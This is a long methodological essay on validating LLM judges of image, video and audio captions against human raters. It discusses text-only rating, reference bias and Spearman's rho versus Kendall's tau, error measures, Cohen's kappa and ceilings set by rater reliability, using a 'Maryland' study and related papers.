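Showing the students only the texts the judge sees is still a good design, because any disagreement then has to come from how the texts were compared. If the students had watched the clips, a disagreement could have meant either that the judge had compared the texts badly or that the reference was misleading. The design is useful for choosing between two judges or two versions of a prompt, where the references stay the same.

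Reading also takes less time than watching, which is a strong reason to have raters work from text when the videos are long. That reason is weak for the Maryland clips, which last ten seconds each, because each student could have played all 200 once in about 33 minutes.

Raters don't need to see the image for some purposes, such as judging how similar a caption is to a reference. Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr against people who never saw the images. Each task showed a worker one reference and two candidate sentences and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. The researchers didn't define similarity or mention that the sentences described images, although some workers commented that they were imagining the scene. Three workers judged each triplet, and the majority vote decided the winner. The researchers repeated this with about 50 references for the same image, and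 the candidate that won more triplets won the pair. They then counted how often CIDEr and other metrics gave the winner the higher score.

CIDEr is meant to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write about an image. Text-only raters can judge this because the descriptions contain everything they need. Vedantam and colleagues distinguish this resemblance from quality, since the most typical description is often not the one people like best.

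Fifty references also protect against omissions much better than one does. If one writer leaves out the wind, another will probably mention it, and most of the metrics that Vedantam and colleagues tested became more accurate with more references. By contrast, the Maryland study aims to measure whether a model registers the sounds in a clip, and descriptions are only indirect evidence of that.

Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026), in *Theia*, had another reason to withhold the images from their judge. They used two Qwen models, one small and one larger, to caption 100,000 photographs of disasters. The captions are meant for data-free distillation, which trains a small model from a large one when the original images are unavailable. The model being trained will have only the captions, so the researchers wanted to know whether the text kept the important information. They also argue that a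 judge with access to the image would interpret the scene independently, when its task was to measure how far two captions agree.

The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the two models' captions an average agreement score of 78.65 out of 100. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy. For one photograph of a wrecked military aircraft, the smaller model described a partly submerged pleasure boat. A judge that can't see the image can tell that the captions differ, but not which is right.

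Giano and colleagues therefore also checked the judge against crowdworkers' labels that came with the photographs. The labels covered 43 kinds of incident, such as fires and car accidents. For each label, the judge decided from the caption alone whether it described that kind of incident. Of the incidents the judge found in the smaller model's captions, 77.6% matched the crowdworkers' labels, and the other 9,859 were apparent false alarms.

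When the researchers looked at photographs behind some of the disagreements, they found that the captions had sometimes correctly described bicycle accidents that were plainly visible but that the labellers had missed. As in the wind example, a faulty human reference made correct details count as errors, and the judge could not detect this. The labels were also inconsistent, with one small, contained fire marked as "on fire" and a very similar one not.

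Giano and colleagues conclude that their accuracy figures are a lower bound on how well the models describe the images. This conclusion is too strong, because they inspected only cases where the judge's answer differed from the label. If a caption and a label contained the same mistake, the caption counted as correct and nobody checked it against the photograph. They also don't report how many of the 9,859 were labelling errors.

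### What changes when raters see the image

*Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the most encouraging evidence for text-only rating. The researchers placed 18 images in Wikipedia articles and had crowdworkers write descriptions to replace them. Sixteen blind or low-vision participants rated 68 of these descriptions, and each description received four ratings. Fifty-nine sighted participants, after exclusions, rated descriptions both before and after seeing the image. The questions covered overall quality, how well the reader could imagine the image, and whether the details were relevant to the article.

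The sighted participants' average ratings correlated significantly with those of the blind and low-vision participants on every question. This result did not change qualitatively when the sighted participants saw the image.

The result supports the Maryland design less than it first appears to. The blind and low-vision participants couldn't check the descriptions against the images either, so both groups could rate a false but plausible description highly. There were probably few false descriptions, since the writers could see the images and were trying to help. Captioning models that report barking from a silent dog are a harder test. The sighted participants could also see their first answers while giving their second, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

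The same data contain a slight sign that seeing the image mattered. CLIPScore is an automatic metric that compares embeddings of a description and its image. Its correlation with sighted participants' overall ratings was −0.013 before they saw the image and 0.139 afterwards. For a version that also used the Wikipedia article, the correlation rose from 0.238 to 0.331. With only 68 descriptions, changes of this size could be due to chance.

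*ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman et al., 2023) used the same before-and-after procedure on a larger set of 204 descriptions by Wikipedia editors. It compared people's ratings with two types of metric, both with access to the image. Similarity-based metrics such as CLIPScore measure how close the image's embedding is to the description's. Likelihood-based metrics measure the probability a language model assigns to the description, given the image.

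The similarity-based metrics all agreed less with people who had not yet seen the image. For CLIPScore, the difference in correlation was 0.17. Most of it came from descriptions that participants had flagged as possibly wrong, because the metric could penalise these mistakes but readers could not spot them. Without those descriptions, the difference fell to 0.03. For the other two similarity-based metrics, it fell from 0.17 to 0.09 and from 0.13 to 0.05.

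A modest number of inaccurate descriptions was enough to change a correlation noticeably. At least one participant flagged a possible mistake in 25 of the 204 descriptions, and more than half of the participants did so in only six. On average, people rated the flagged descriptions lower than the rest after seeing the image, but not when they had read only the text.

The Maryland students could check more than these readers because they had reference captions. If the references mentioned only typing, the students could tell that a caption with a barking dog was wrong. They could still miss errors involving anything the references omitted or got wrong. But the Maryland judge doesn't have the clip either, so its bias would be the opposite of CLIPScore's, and it should agree better with people who read the text than with people who watch the clip.

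### Metrics that correlate with people and fail simple tests

In *ContextRef*, nearly all the metrics correlated at about 0.4 with the overall ratings participants gave after seeing the image. InstructBLIP reached only 0.2. Kreiss and colleagues then altered the images, descriptions or articles in ten ways, each of which should lower the score. No metric passed all ten checks.

The table shows the percentage of test descriptions for which two of the metrics gave the altered version a lower score. CLIP here is a similarity-based metric that also uses the article, and Frozen is a likelihood-based metric built on the language model GPT-2. The last column shows CLIP after the researchers trained it further on both the altered examples and the human ratings.

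| Alteration | CLIP | Frozen | CLIP after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description moved to another image | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Article replaced by another | 43.9 | 58.5 | 48.8 |
| Words in random order | 67.6 | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| Names and dates replaced | 76.2 | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Typical model errors added, such as wrong colours | 89.3 | 71.4 | 89.3 |
| Unrelated object pasted into the image | 100.0 | 53.7 | 100.0 |
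| Second half of the description rewritten by GPT-2 | 78.1 | 61.0 | 90.2 |
| Extra sentence written by GPT-2 | 65.9 | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | 80.5 | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| Whole description repeated | 65.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Frozen never lowered a description's score when the description was repeated word for word. Over the full set, repetition roughly tripled Frozen's average score. The likelihood-based version of BLIP-2, another metric, was worse than Frozen at matching descriptions to images, and it gave higher scores to more than half of the descriptions after the researchers moved them to the wrong image. InstructBLIP had the lowest correlation of all, but it seemed more sensitive to the alterations than the likelihood-based metrics.

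The extra training made CLIP much more robust, but its correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.30. Anyone choosing between the two versions by correlation alone would have kept the original, which often failed to penalise a repeated description.

This can happen because a correlation reflects only the faults that occur in the sample. Wikipedia editors rarely write the same description twice in a row, so a metric's response to repetition hardly affects how well it matches ratings of their work. The same reasoning applies to the Maryland judge, even though 0.4 is far below 0.816 and an LLM that reasons about two captions probably doesn't share Frozen's preference for repetition. The judge's correlation was computed on 200 captions, so it is little evidence of how the judge would treat a fault that those captions seldom contain.

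### Whether a reference biases the people who read it

Machine translation researchers have long debated a similar question. They often ask people to rate a translation by comparing it with a human reference translation, without seeing the original text. Raters then need to know only the target language, but they may favour translations that happen to share the reference's wording.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation*, concluded that the reference strongly biases raters. They had 25 people rate the same 100 translations from Chinese into English. Five raters used the Chinese original, and the other twenty worked in four groups, each with a different reference set. Raters with the same reference agreed slightly more than raters with different ones. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.197, compared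 with 0.163. The reported 99% confidence intervals, about ±0.01, didn't overlap.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found several errors in those intervals. Fomicheva and Specia had estimated them by resampling their data, but their released code used only 50 resamples, each smaller than the full data set and drawn without replacement. The intervals also covered too small a share of the resampled values. After Ma and colleagues corrected these errors, the intervals overlapped.

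Fomicheva and Specia had also pointed to differences in average rating between groups given different references. Ma and colleagues found that individual raters given the same reference could differ even more, by up to 0.97 points on the five-point scale.

Overlapping intervals don't show that the reference has no effect, and the raters agreed so little that the data could hardly settle the question. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with the same 100 translations and another 70 from English into Spanish. Professional translators corrected each machine translation using the original text, without seeing the reference. Other people then rated each machine translation against the ordinary reference, and separately against its corrected version. The corrected version differs from the machine translation only where something was wrong, so legitimate differences in wording can't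 lower the rating.

The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.885 for Chinese–English and 0.854 for English–Spanish. These correlations should have been lower if raters had been favouring familiar wording. BLEU, which does depend on wording, correlated with the ratings against the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. This is good evidence that people can disregard differences in phrasing, although each rating was an average over at least 15 people, which smooths out individual quirks that would remain in an average over two students.

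The two clear exceptions are more relevant to captions than the high correlations. One Chinese–English translation scored well against its corrected version but badly against the ordinary reference, because the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish data, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as *Un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), while the reference was *Un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues considered both translations correct, but their meanings differ, so raters who compared them properly still gave a good translation a low score.

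Ma and colleagues treat such cases as rare. They probably are in translation, where the reference has to convey the whole sentence. But a ten-word description of a soundtrack doesn't have to mention every sound, so omissions should be much more common. Their experiment is reassuring about paraphrases, such as "crinkling" for "crumpling", but not about sounds the reference leaves out, such as wind.

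References can also affect how well an automatic score appears to perform. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, had linguists paraphrase existing reference translations, which tend to be uniform and to stay close to the phrasing of the original language. With the paraphrased references, automatic metrics correlated better with human evaluation of English–German systems. A validation result obtained with one set of references may therefore not hold for the same metric with another set.

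### Listeners compared with a judge that reads only metadata

Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested both links at once in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*. The captions in their benchmark describe how someone speaks, including voice, accent, pace and emotion. The judge compares each caption with metadata about the recording, such as "female", "high-pitched", "measured speed" and "awed", and scores the match from 1 to 10. The final score is the average of three runs from each of three LLMs, one of which is Qwen3-32B, also the Maryland judge.

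The researchers first checked whether Qwen3-32B could compare a caption with the metadata. They had another LLM write or select deliberately bad captions for 434 recordings, and all five kinds scored well below the good ones. Captions that belonged to a different speaker scored 6.41 points lower, and captions that hedged false claims with phrases like "may suggest" scored 7.46 points lower. But on a separate scale for invented details, the judge did not consistently treat the hedged claims as serious. This may be a concern for the Maryland study, given the marks for a hedged guess in the baby example.

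In the human study, people listened to the recordings and never saw the metadata. Each of the 100 trials had one recording and two captions by different systems, in random order, and the listener chose the caption that better described the speaking style. The 14 systems were 13 captioning models and a set of "oracle" captions that an LLM had written from the metadata. Chandra and colleagues deliberately included many pairs that the judge had scored nearly equally, because it is most likely to misrank those. Two of the 15 participants failed the attention checks, which left 13 listeners and 1,300 votes.

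The listeners often disagreed. Two listeners chose the same caption 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.347. They were unanimous on only 11 caption pairs and split almost evenly on 45. Chandra and colleagues therefore compared the judge with the majority vote.

The judge's average score favoured the same caption as the majority on 85.9% of the 99 pairs where it had a preference (95% confidence interval 77.8% to 91.9%). Cohen's kappa was 0.717. Each of the three LLMs did nearly as well alone, at 82.3% to 84.8%. But Qwen3-32B scored both captions equally in 35 of the 100 pairs, so its 83.1% covers only the other 65.

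The judge matched the majority more often when the difference between two scores was larger. The researchers divided the range of differences into five equal parts. From the smallest differences to the largest, the judge matched the majority on 73.3%, 80.0%, 87.5%, 92.0% and 93.3% of pairs. Each part had only 15 to 25 pairs, and the result for the smallest differences, 11 out of 15, could be chance.

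Chandra and colleagues also ranked the 14 systems from the listeners' votes alone, using a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.895 with the judge's, and the same five systems came last in both.

The listeners' agreement with the judge is much better evidence for a text-only judge than a correlation with text-only raters. If the metadata had been badly wrong or had left out most of what people notice in a voice, the listeners would have preferred different captions. The metadata were therefore good enough to rank most of the systems. But AudioCaps descriptions may not be as good, and choosing the better of two captions is easier than placing one on a scale from 0 to 1.

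The two rankings differed at the top. The judge gave the oracle captions an average of 9.86 and those from MOSS-Audio, a general-purpose audio model, 6.32. MOSS-Audio came out slightly ahead in the listeners' votes, although the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Each system appeared in only about 14 pairs on average, which is too few to show that the two are equally good, but the votes don't support the judge's 3.5-point lead for the oracle captions.

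An LLM wrote the oracle captions from the same metadata that the judge used to score them, so they were almost certain to match it and had an advantage with the judge. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this possible closed loop in their limitations. Raters who compared the captions with the metadata would very probably have put the oracle captions far ahead too, and they would have agreed with the judge more than the listeners did.

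## What Spearman's rho computes and what it discards

An exercise like the Maryland human study produces two scores for every caption, one from people and one from the judge. Spearman's rho reduces these to a single number that depends only on how each set of scores ranks the captions. It is high when people and the judge rank the captions in a similar order, even if the scores themselves differ.

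### From scores to ranks

Rho is a Pearson correlation computed on ranks. The Pearson correlation, written $r$, measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. Let $u_i$ be how far the human score of caption $i$ lies above or below the average human score, and let $v_i$ be the same for the judge's score. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum v_i^2}}$$

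To get rho, a researcher replaces the lowest human score with 1, the next lowest with 2 and so on, does the same with the judge's scores, and puts the ranks into this formula. If no two scores in either set are equal, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of captions and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of caption $i$. Five invented captions show how this works.

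| Caption | Human score | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The Pearson correlation of the raw scores is similar, at 0.93.

The judge's error on caption A is 0.3, six times its error on caption B, but each counts as an error of one rank in the calculation. Rho would still be 0.9 if the judge had given A any score between 0.2 and 0.6.

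### Ties

Raters often give several captions the same score. The usual solution is to give each tied caption the average of the ranks the group occupies. Two captions that share the lowest score both get rank 1.5, and if forty share a lowest score of 0, each gets rank 20.5.

The short formula is exact only when there are no ties. Suppose human raters rank five captions from A (lowest) to E (highest) without ties, while the judge gives A to D a 0 and E a 1. The Pearson formula on averaged ranks gives 0.71, but the short formula gives 0.75. Researchers should therefore use the Pearson formula when many captions share a score.

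The Maryland judge's scores probably cluster, since even the six printed sound scores include ties. Selvakumar and colleagues don't mention ties, but standard statistical software automatically averages the ranks of tied scores, so the paper's coefficients are probably correct in this respect.

A judge can also get a high rho while giving many captions the same score. If a person ranks 200 captions without ties, and a judge gives 1 to the better half and 0 to the worse half, rho is 0.87, which is higher than either of the Maryland values. This judge never contradicts the person's ranking, but it can't distinguish the best caption from the hundredth best.

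A judge that makes only coarse distinctions could therefore still reach a rho of 0.816. The Maryland sample pools two kinds of clip, so it could easily contain a coarse division.

### What 0.816 means for a pair of captions

Rho is hard to interpret directly because it isn't a percentage of anything. A more intuitive measure is how often the judge and the human raters would disagree about which of two randomly chosen captions is better.

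Kendall's tau measures this directly, as the share of pairs that the judge and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The five captions above form ten pairs, and the judge reverses only A and B, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

There is no exact conversion from rho to tau, but there is an approximate one if the two sets of scores are roughly bivariate normal. This means that both follow a bell curve and that their scatter plot is an oval cloud. The first step converts rho to a Pearson correlation, as medical researchers do when they pool studies that report different coefficients. *Association between Serum Vitamin C and the Blood Pressure* is an example. The second step converts that to tau:

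$$r = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

The share of pairs that the judge and the raters put in opposite orders is then $(1-\tau)/2$. For the Maryland judge's sound scores, a rho of 0.816 gives an $r$ of 0.829 and a tau of 0.622, so the judge and the raters would disagree on the order of about 19% of pairs. For the picture scores, the share is about 23%.

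| Spearman's rho | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.732 (Maryland, picture) | 23% |
| 0.816 (Maryland, sound) | 19% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

Reversing nearly one pair in five is more disagreement than most readers would expect from a "strong correlation". But most of the reversals should involve captions of similar quality. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, then under the same assumption of normality the judge would reverse about 30% of the pairs that people scored 0.15 apart, 15% of those 0.3 apart and 2% of those 0.6 apart. Chandra and colleagues observed a similar pattern with speaking-style captions, where their judge agreed with listeners more often when its two scores were further apart.

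These percentages are rough because scores between 0 and 1 that cluster on a few values don't follow a bell curve, and because tied pairs have no order. Selvakumar and colleagues could use an exact count instead, since their 200 captions form 19,900 pairs.

The conversion also shows why coefficients of different kinds shouldn't be compared directly. Chan and colleagues reported a Kendall's tau of 0.616 for CLAIR, the LLM judge of image captions. That is almost the same as the tau of 0.622 that corresponds to a rho of 0.816, even though 0.616 looks much weaker than 0.816. The comparison is loose because the datasets and the number of ties differ.

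### How far the values could move

Another sample of 200 captions would have given somewhat different correlations. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives a formula for the uncertainty that uses an estimate studied by Bonett and Wright. The 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\text{artanh}(\rho) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}\right)$$

Artanh stretches the scale near 1, where correlations have little room to vary upwards, so that the error becomes roughly symmetrical. Tanh converts the result back. For the sound scores, artanh(0.816) is 1.145 and the margin is 0.161, which gives an interval from 0.75 to 0.86. For the picture scores, the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.80. Over these intervals, the judge and the raters would order 16% to 22% of pairs in opposite ways for sound, and 20% to 27% for picture.

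Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared LLM judges with human raters on 300 answers and computed the intervals by bootstrapping, or resampling the data thousands of times and recalculating the coefficient each time. For a rho of 0.303, the bootstrap interval was 0.194 to 0.405, and the formula gives the same interval to three decimal places.

The Maryland intervals assume 200 independent captions, which may be optimistic. Selvakumar and colleagues show the same video of a black bird both with its own soundtrack and with a replacement, so some videos may be in the sample twice. Several captions could also describe the same clip if the sample includes captions from more than one model. If the 200 captions contained only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval for sound would widen to 0.72 to 0.88. None of these intervals includes the uncertainty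 from having only two raters.

The two intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that the judge is better at scoring sound than picture. If the two correlations came from separate samples, the difference between them would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But both come from the same captions, so a proper test would repeatedly resample the captions and recompute both correlations each time.

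### Why a tiny p-value says little

Researchers often report a p-value next to rho. It is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true correlation were zero. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the judge's scores are somehow related to the human scores, which would be true of almost any working judge.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) read more into the p-value than this in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They changed single facts stored in a language model, such as the country a railway station is in, and asked the model questions that depended on the new fact. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 5 for factuality and fluency, and human raters scored 100 of them with the same rubric. Rho was 0.855 for factuality and 0.753 for fluency, with p-values of $1.2 \times 10^{-29}$ and $1.6 \times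 10^{-19}$. Ye and colleagues write that the tiny p-values indicate high consistency with the human ratings, and that this "demonstrates the reliability and quality of the LLM Judge".

The correlations are good evidence for the judge, but the p-values add almost nothing to them. On a sample as large as Maryland's, a rho of only 0.24 would give a p-value below 0.001, yet a judge with that rho would reverse about 42% of pairs. Selvakumar and colleagues report no p-values, which doesn't weaken their paper.

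A small p-value can also accompany a very imprecise estimate. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges' self-consistency with their performance on existing benchmarks. For one comparison across thirteen models, they report a rho of 0.802 with a p-value below 0.001. The formula above gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect, although the formula is less reliable for such a small sample.

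### The same rho for very different scores

Rho depends only on order, so any change to the judge's scores that preserves their order leaves rho the same. A researcher could add 0.2 to every score, square them all or take their square roots, and the correlation with the human ratings would still be 0.816.

Rho uses only the order of the scores, which is sometimes an advantage. If one rater is lenient and another strict but they agree about which captions are better, rho is still high. It suits a study that only needs to rank captions.

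The Maryland study, however, makes claims about amounts, above all that fidelity for sound falls from 60% to 23%. Rescaling the judge's scores would change the relative size of this fall. Suppose for simplicity that every factual caption scores 0.60 and every counterfactual one 0.23, a relative fall of 62%. Squaring the scores would give averages of 0.36 and 0.05, a fall of 85%. Taking their square roots would give 0.77 and 0.48, a fall of 38%.

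All of these judges would have the same rho with the human raters, so rho can't support a claim about the size of a fall, or the claim that blocking the route from the picture improves fidelity for sound by about 50%.

Rescaling can change which group has the higher average. If one model's two captions score 0.5 and 0.5, and another's score 0 and 0.9, the first model has the higher average, 0.50 to 0.45. After the scores are squared, it has the lower average, 0.25 to 0.41. Reversing a gap as wide as 60% to 23% would take a much more extreme distortion, so the direction of the Maryland result is more reliable than its size.

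Ranks also reduce the influence of extreme scores. In Ye and colleagues' study, the Pearson correlation for fluency was 0.861, while rho was 0.753. The average fluency score was above 4 out of 5, so most answers probably scored 4 or 5. A few garbled answers that both the judge and the people scored near 0 would raise the Pearson correlation a lot, but rho treats them only as the lowest-ranked answers. Rho then depends more on whether the judge can separate the 4s from the 5s, which is harder.

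### Measures of error

Two simple measures do depend on the actual scores. Tiwari uses both, with $J_i$ for the judge's score and $H_i$ for the human score of item $i$:

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |J_i-H_i|, \qquad \text{signed bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (J_i-H_i)$$

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score. The signed bias is positive if the judge scores higher than the humans on average and negative if it scores lower. A judge with a bias near zero can still be inaccurate, because large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

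The table shows these measures for the five captions from the start of this section. The last column shows the relative fall from 60% to 23% after the same change, again with all captions in a group getting the same score.

| Judge's scores | Rho | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.13 | +0.07 | 62% |
| 0.2 added | 0.9 | 0.27 | +0.27 | 46% |
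| Squared | 0.9 | 0.14 | −0.10 | 85% |
| Square root | 0.9 | 0.25 | +0.23 | 38% |

Tiwari's study shows how large these errors can be. A small language model answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people and two LLMs that can run on an ordinary computer, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100. The scores from both LLMs were too high.

| Judge | Rho | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
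|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 27.71 | +23.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.303 | 18.64 | +9.54 |

Llama's bias is almost as large as its mean absolute error, so most of its error is overscoring. Subtracting 23 points from all its scores would remove the bias but leave rho at 0.258. A judge could also order answers well but overscore them by 23 points, and rho would not show the overscoring.

A higher correlation also doesn't always mean a smaller error. Qwen's Pearson correlation with people was highest on questions of factual knowledge (0.678) and much lower on following instructions (0.154), yet its mean absolute error was larger on factual knowledge (19.46 points, compared with 16.39). This can happen when people give all the answers in a group similar scores. A judge that gives roughly the right score every time will then have small errors, even if it doesn't rank the answers as people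 do.

Even a bias much smaller than Llama's would matter for the Maryland result. If the judge overscored sound by 10 points on both kinds of clip, about as much as Qwen did, the correct averages would be 50% and 13%, a relative fall of 74%. If it underscored by 10 points, they would be 70% and 33%, a fall of 53%. The difference would be 37 percentage points in both cases, so it is a safer way to report the result than a relative fall. But this holds only if the bias is equal on both kinds of clip, and rho can't show that either.

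An error of scale is usually easier to fix than an error of order. If a judge is known to score 10 points too high, a researcher can subtract 10, and van den Burg and colleagues correct more complicated distortions in a similar way by mapping judge grades to human grades. But a mapping that keeps the judge's order can't correct pairs the judge ranked the wrong way round. Rho is therefore a reasonable measure of how good a judge could become after rescaling. Selvakumar and colleagues used the raw scores, so their results still contain the errors of scale.

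Computing the bias and the mean absolute error would require no new ratings, because both need only the 200 pairs of scores behind the correlation.

### Cohen's kappa and percentage agreement

When raters choose from a few categories instead of scoring on a continuous scale, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which they choose the same category. *AVSCap* (2026), a study of models that caption videos with sound, uses this measure to check its judge. A person and the judge independently decide whether the caption mentions each event in a clip, and the percentage of matching decisions is computed separately for visual events, sounds, and events that combine the two.

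Yes-or-no decisions about events avoid much of the trouble with scales. If a model mentions 60% of sounds in one condition and 23% in another, the 37-point drop has a clear meaning. A fidelity score of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the caption has half the sounds, or that it has the main sound and an invented one.

High percentage agreement can come about by chance, though. Suppose a person and a judge each decide that 90 of 100 captions miss the sound. Even if they made their decisions independently, they would be expected to agree on 82 captions, because both would usually say "missed". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

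$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two agreed on 90% of the captions, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90. The correction would matter for counterfactual clips, where captions usually miss the sound.

Ordinary kappa doesn't suit a scale from 0 to 1, because scores of 0.80 and 0.85 would count as complete disagreement. Researchers can group the scores into a few bands, or use a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. Unlike rho, kappa falls if the judge puts captions in the right order but in the wrong bands.

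### Judges that pass one test and fail the other

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 LLM judges on both correlation and agreement. Their task resembles the Maryland one because the judges and human raters both compared an answer with a reference answer they treated as correct. The answers came from systems that look up documents before responding. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1.

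Han and colleagues first required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 judges passed. They then computed each judge's kappa with the three human raters and compared it with the raters' average kappa with each other, 0.801. A judge failed this second test if its kappa was more than one standard deviation below the human average. This left 27 judges, 23 within the human range and four above it. GPT-4o was among the nine that failed, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

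Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough to validate a judge. Their example is a judge that scores everything 0.3 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. The reasoning is sound, but the example is hypothetical and none of the 54 judges resembles it. The nine that failed the agreement test had correlations from 0.800 to 0.823, and all 27 that passed had at least 0.826, so a stricter correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same judges.

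The scoring scale may explain why the second test changed so little. With only three possible scores, a harsh judge can't lower every score by the same amount. It will lower some from 1 to 0.5 and leave others unchanged, which changes the ranking and reduces correlation as well as agreement. On a finer scale like Maryland's, a judge can be 0.1 too generous almost everywhere without changing the ranking, so correlation can more easily stay high while agreement falls.

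The cutoff for passing was also somewhat arbitrary. The standard deviation in the agreement test comes from only three pairs of people. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754 while Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753, which shouldn't happen if the human average and standard deviation are the same for every judge, as the published formula implies. Allowing judges within 1.96 standard deviations instead of one would have raised the number that passed from 27 to 33.

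The Maryland judge's 0.816 for sound can't be grouped with the nine that failed, because Han and colleagues used a different coefficient and a different scale, and their raters agreed closely with each other, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. But their results still show that a judge can pass the customary threshold of 0.80 and agree with people noticeably less than people agree with each other.

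### How 0.8 compares with other published values

Han and colleagues follow a convention that calls correlations of 0.80 or more "very strong" and those from 0.60 to 0.79 "strong". By that standard, the Maryland judge's correlation is very strong for sound and strong for picture. These labels are the same whatever the judge is used for.

Values from other studies are more informative. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used LLMs to judge medical text, such as clinical notes and answers to patients' questions. They compared correlations with experts in 13 of those studies and found a range of 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Ten of the correlations were Pearson and three were Spearman. Both Maryland values are above the median, though 0.732 is only slightly above it.

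The range seems to depend partly on the kind of task. The low values came mostly from judging open-ended counselling and other text on several subjective qualities at once. One judge based on GPT-4o reached only 0.483 on the safety of counselling responses, while a judge of clinical interviewing skills reached 0.92. Comparing a caption with a short reference is a fairly narrow task, so a value around 0.8 is respectable but not surprising.

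The published correlations in the review are probably higher than those a typical judge would get on its first test, because researchers who find that their judge correlates poorly with experts may change the judge or leave out the result.

Li and colleagues also stress that correlation and agreement measure different things and that readers should interpret them separately. Even two measures of agreement can give different impressions of the same judge. In one of the studies they reviewed, a judge of medical dialogues and discharge summaries matched the experts' ratings 80% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.59.

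## How disagreement among raters and the choice of raters change the result

The measures in the previous section treat the human scores as a fixed standard. But two people who read the same caption and references often give different scores, and one person may score a caption differently a week later. A judge can't predict this random variation, so even an ideal judge wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could reach depends on how consistent the raters are, which Selvakumar and colleagues don't report.

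### The ceiling on a judge's correlation

Let $M$ be the average score a caption would get from hundreds of people like the two Maryland students. One rater's score is $M$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If $k$ people rate each caption independently, averaging their scores reduces the error variance to $\sigma_e^2/k$.

The best possible judge would give every caption exactly $M$. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, study tests in which people rate the quality of audio and video. They derive the ideal judge's Pearson correlation with the panel's average score, $\bar H$:

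$$\text{corr}(M,\bar H)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_e^2/k}}=\sqrt{R_k}$$

The fraction under the root, $R_k$, is the panel's reliability, which is the share of the variance in the panel's averages that comes from differences between captions rather than the raters' random errors. The judge's correlation can be at most $\sqrt{R_k}$.

Mistakes that all the raters share, such as the deduction for wind, don't lower the ceiling, because they are part of $M$.

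Researchers can estimate the reliability of a single rater, $R_1$, by correlating two raters' scores for the same captions. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average over $k$ raters:

$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

Suppose the Maryland students' ratings for sound correlated at 0.5 with each other and were averaged. The average would have a reliability of 1/1.5 = 0.667, and the ceiling would be 0.816. The judge's correlation for sound was also 0.816, so it would have predicted the average as well as any judge could. If the students' ratings correlated at 0.7, the average would have a reliability of 1.4/1.7 = 0.824, and the ceiling would be 0.907, clearly above the judge's correlation.

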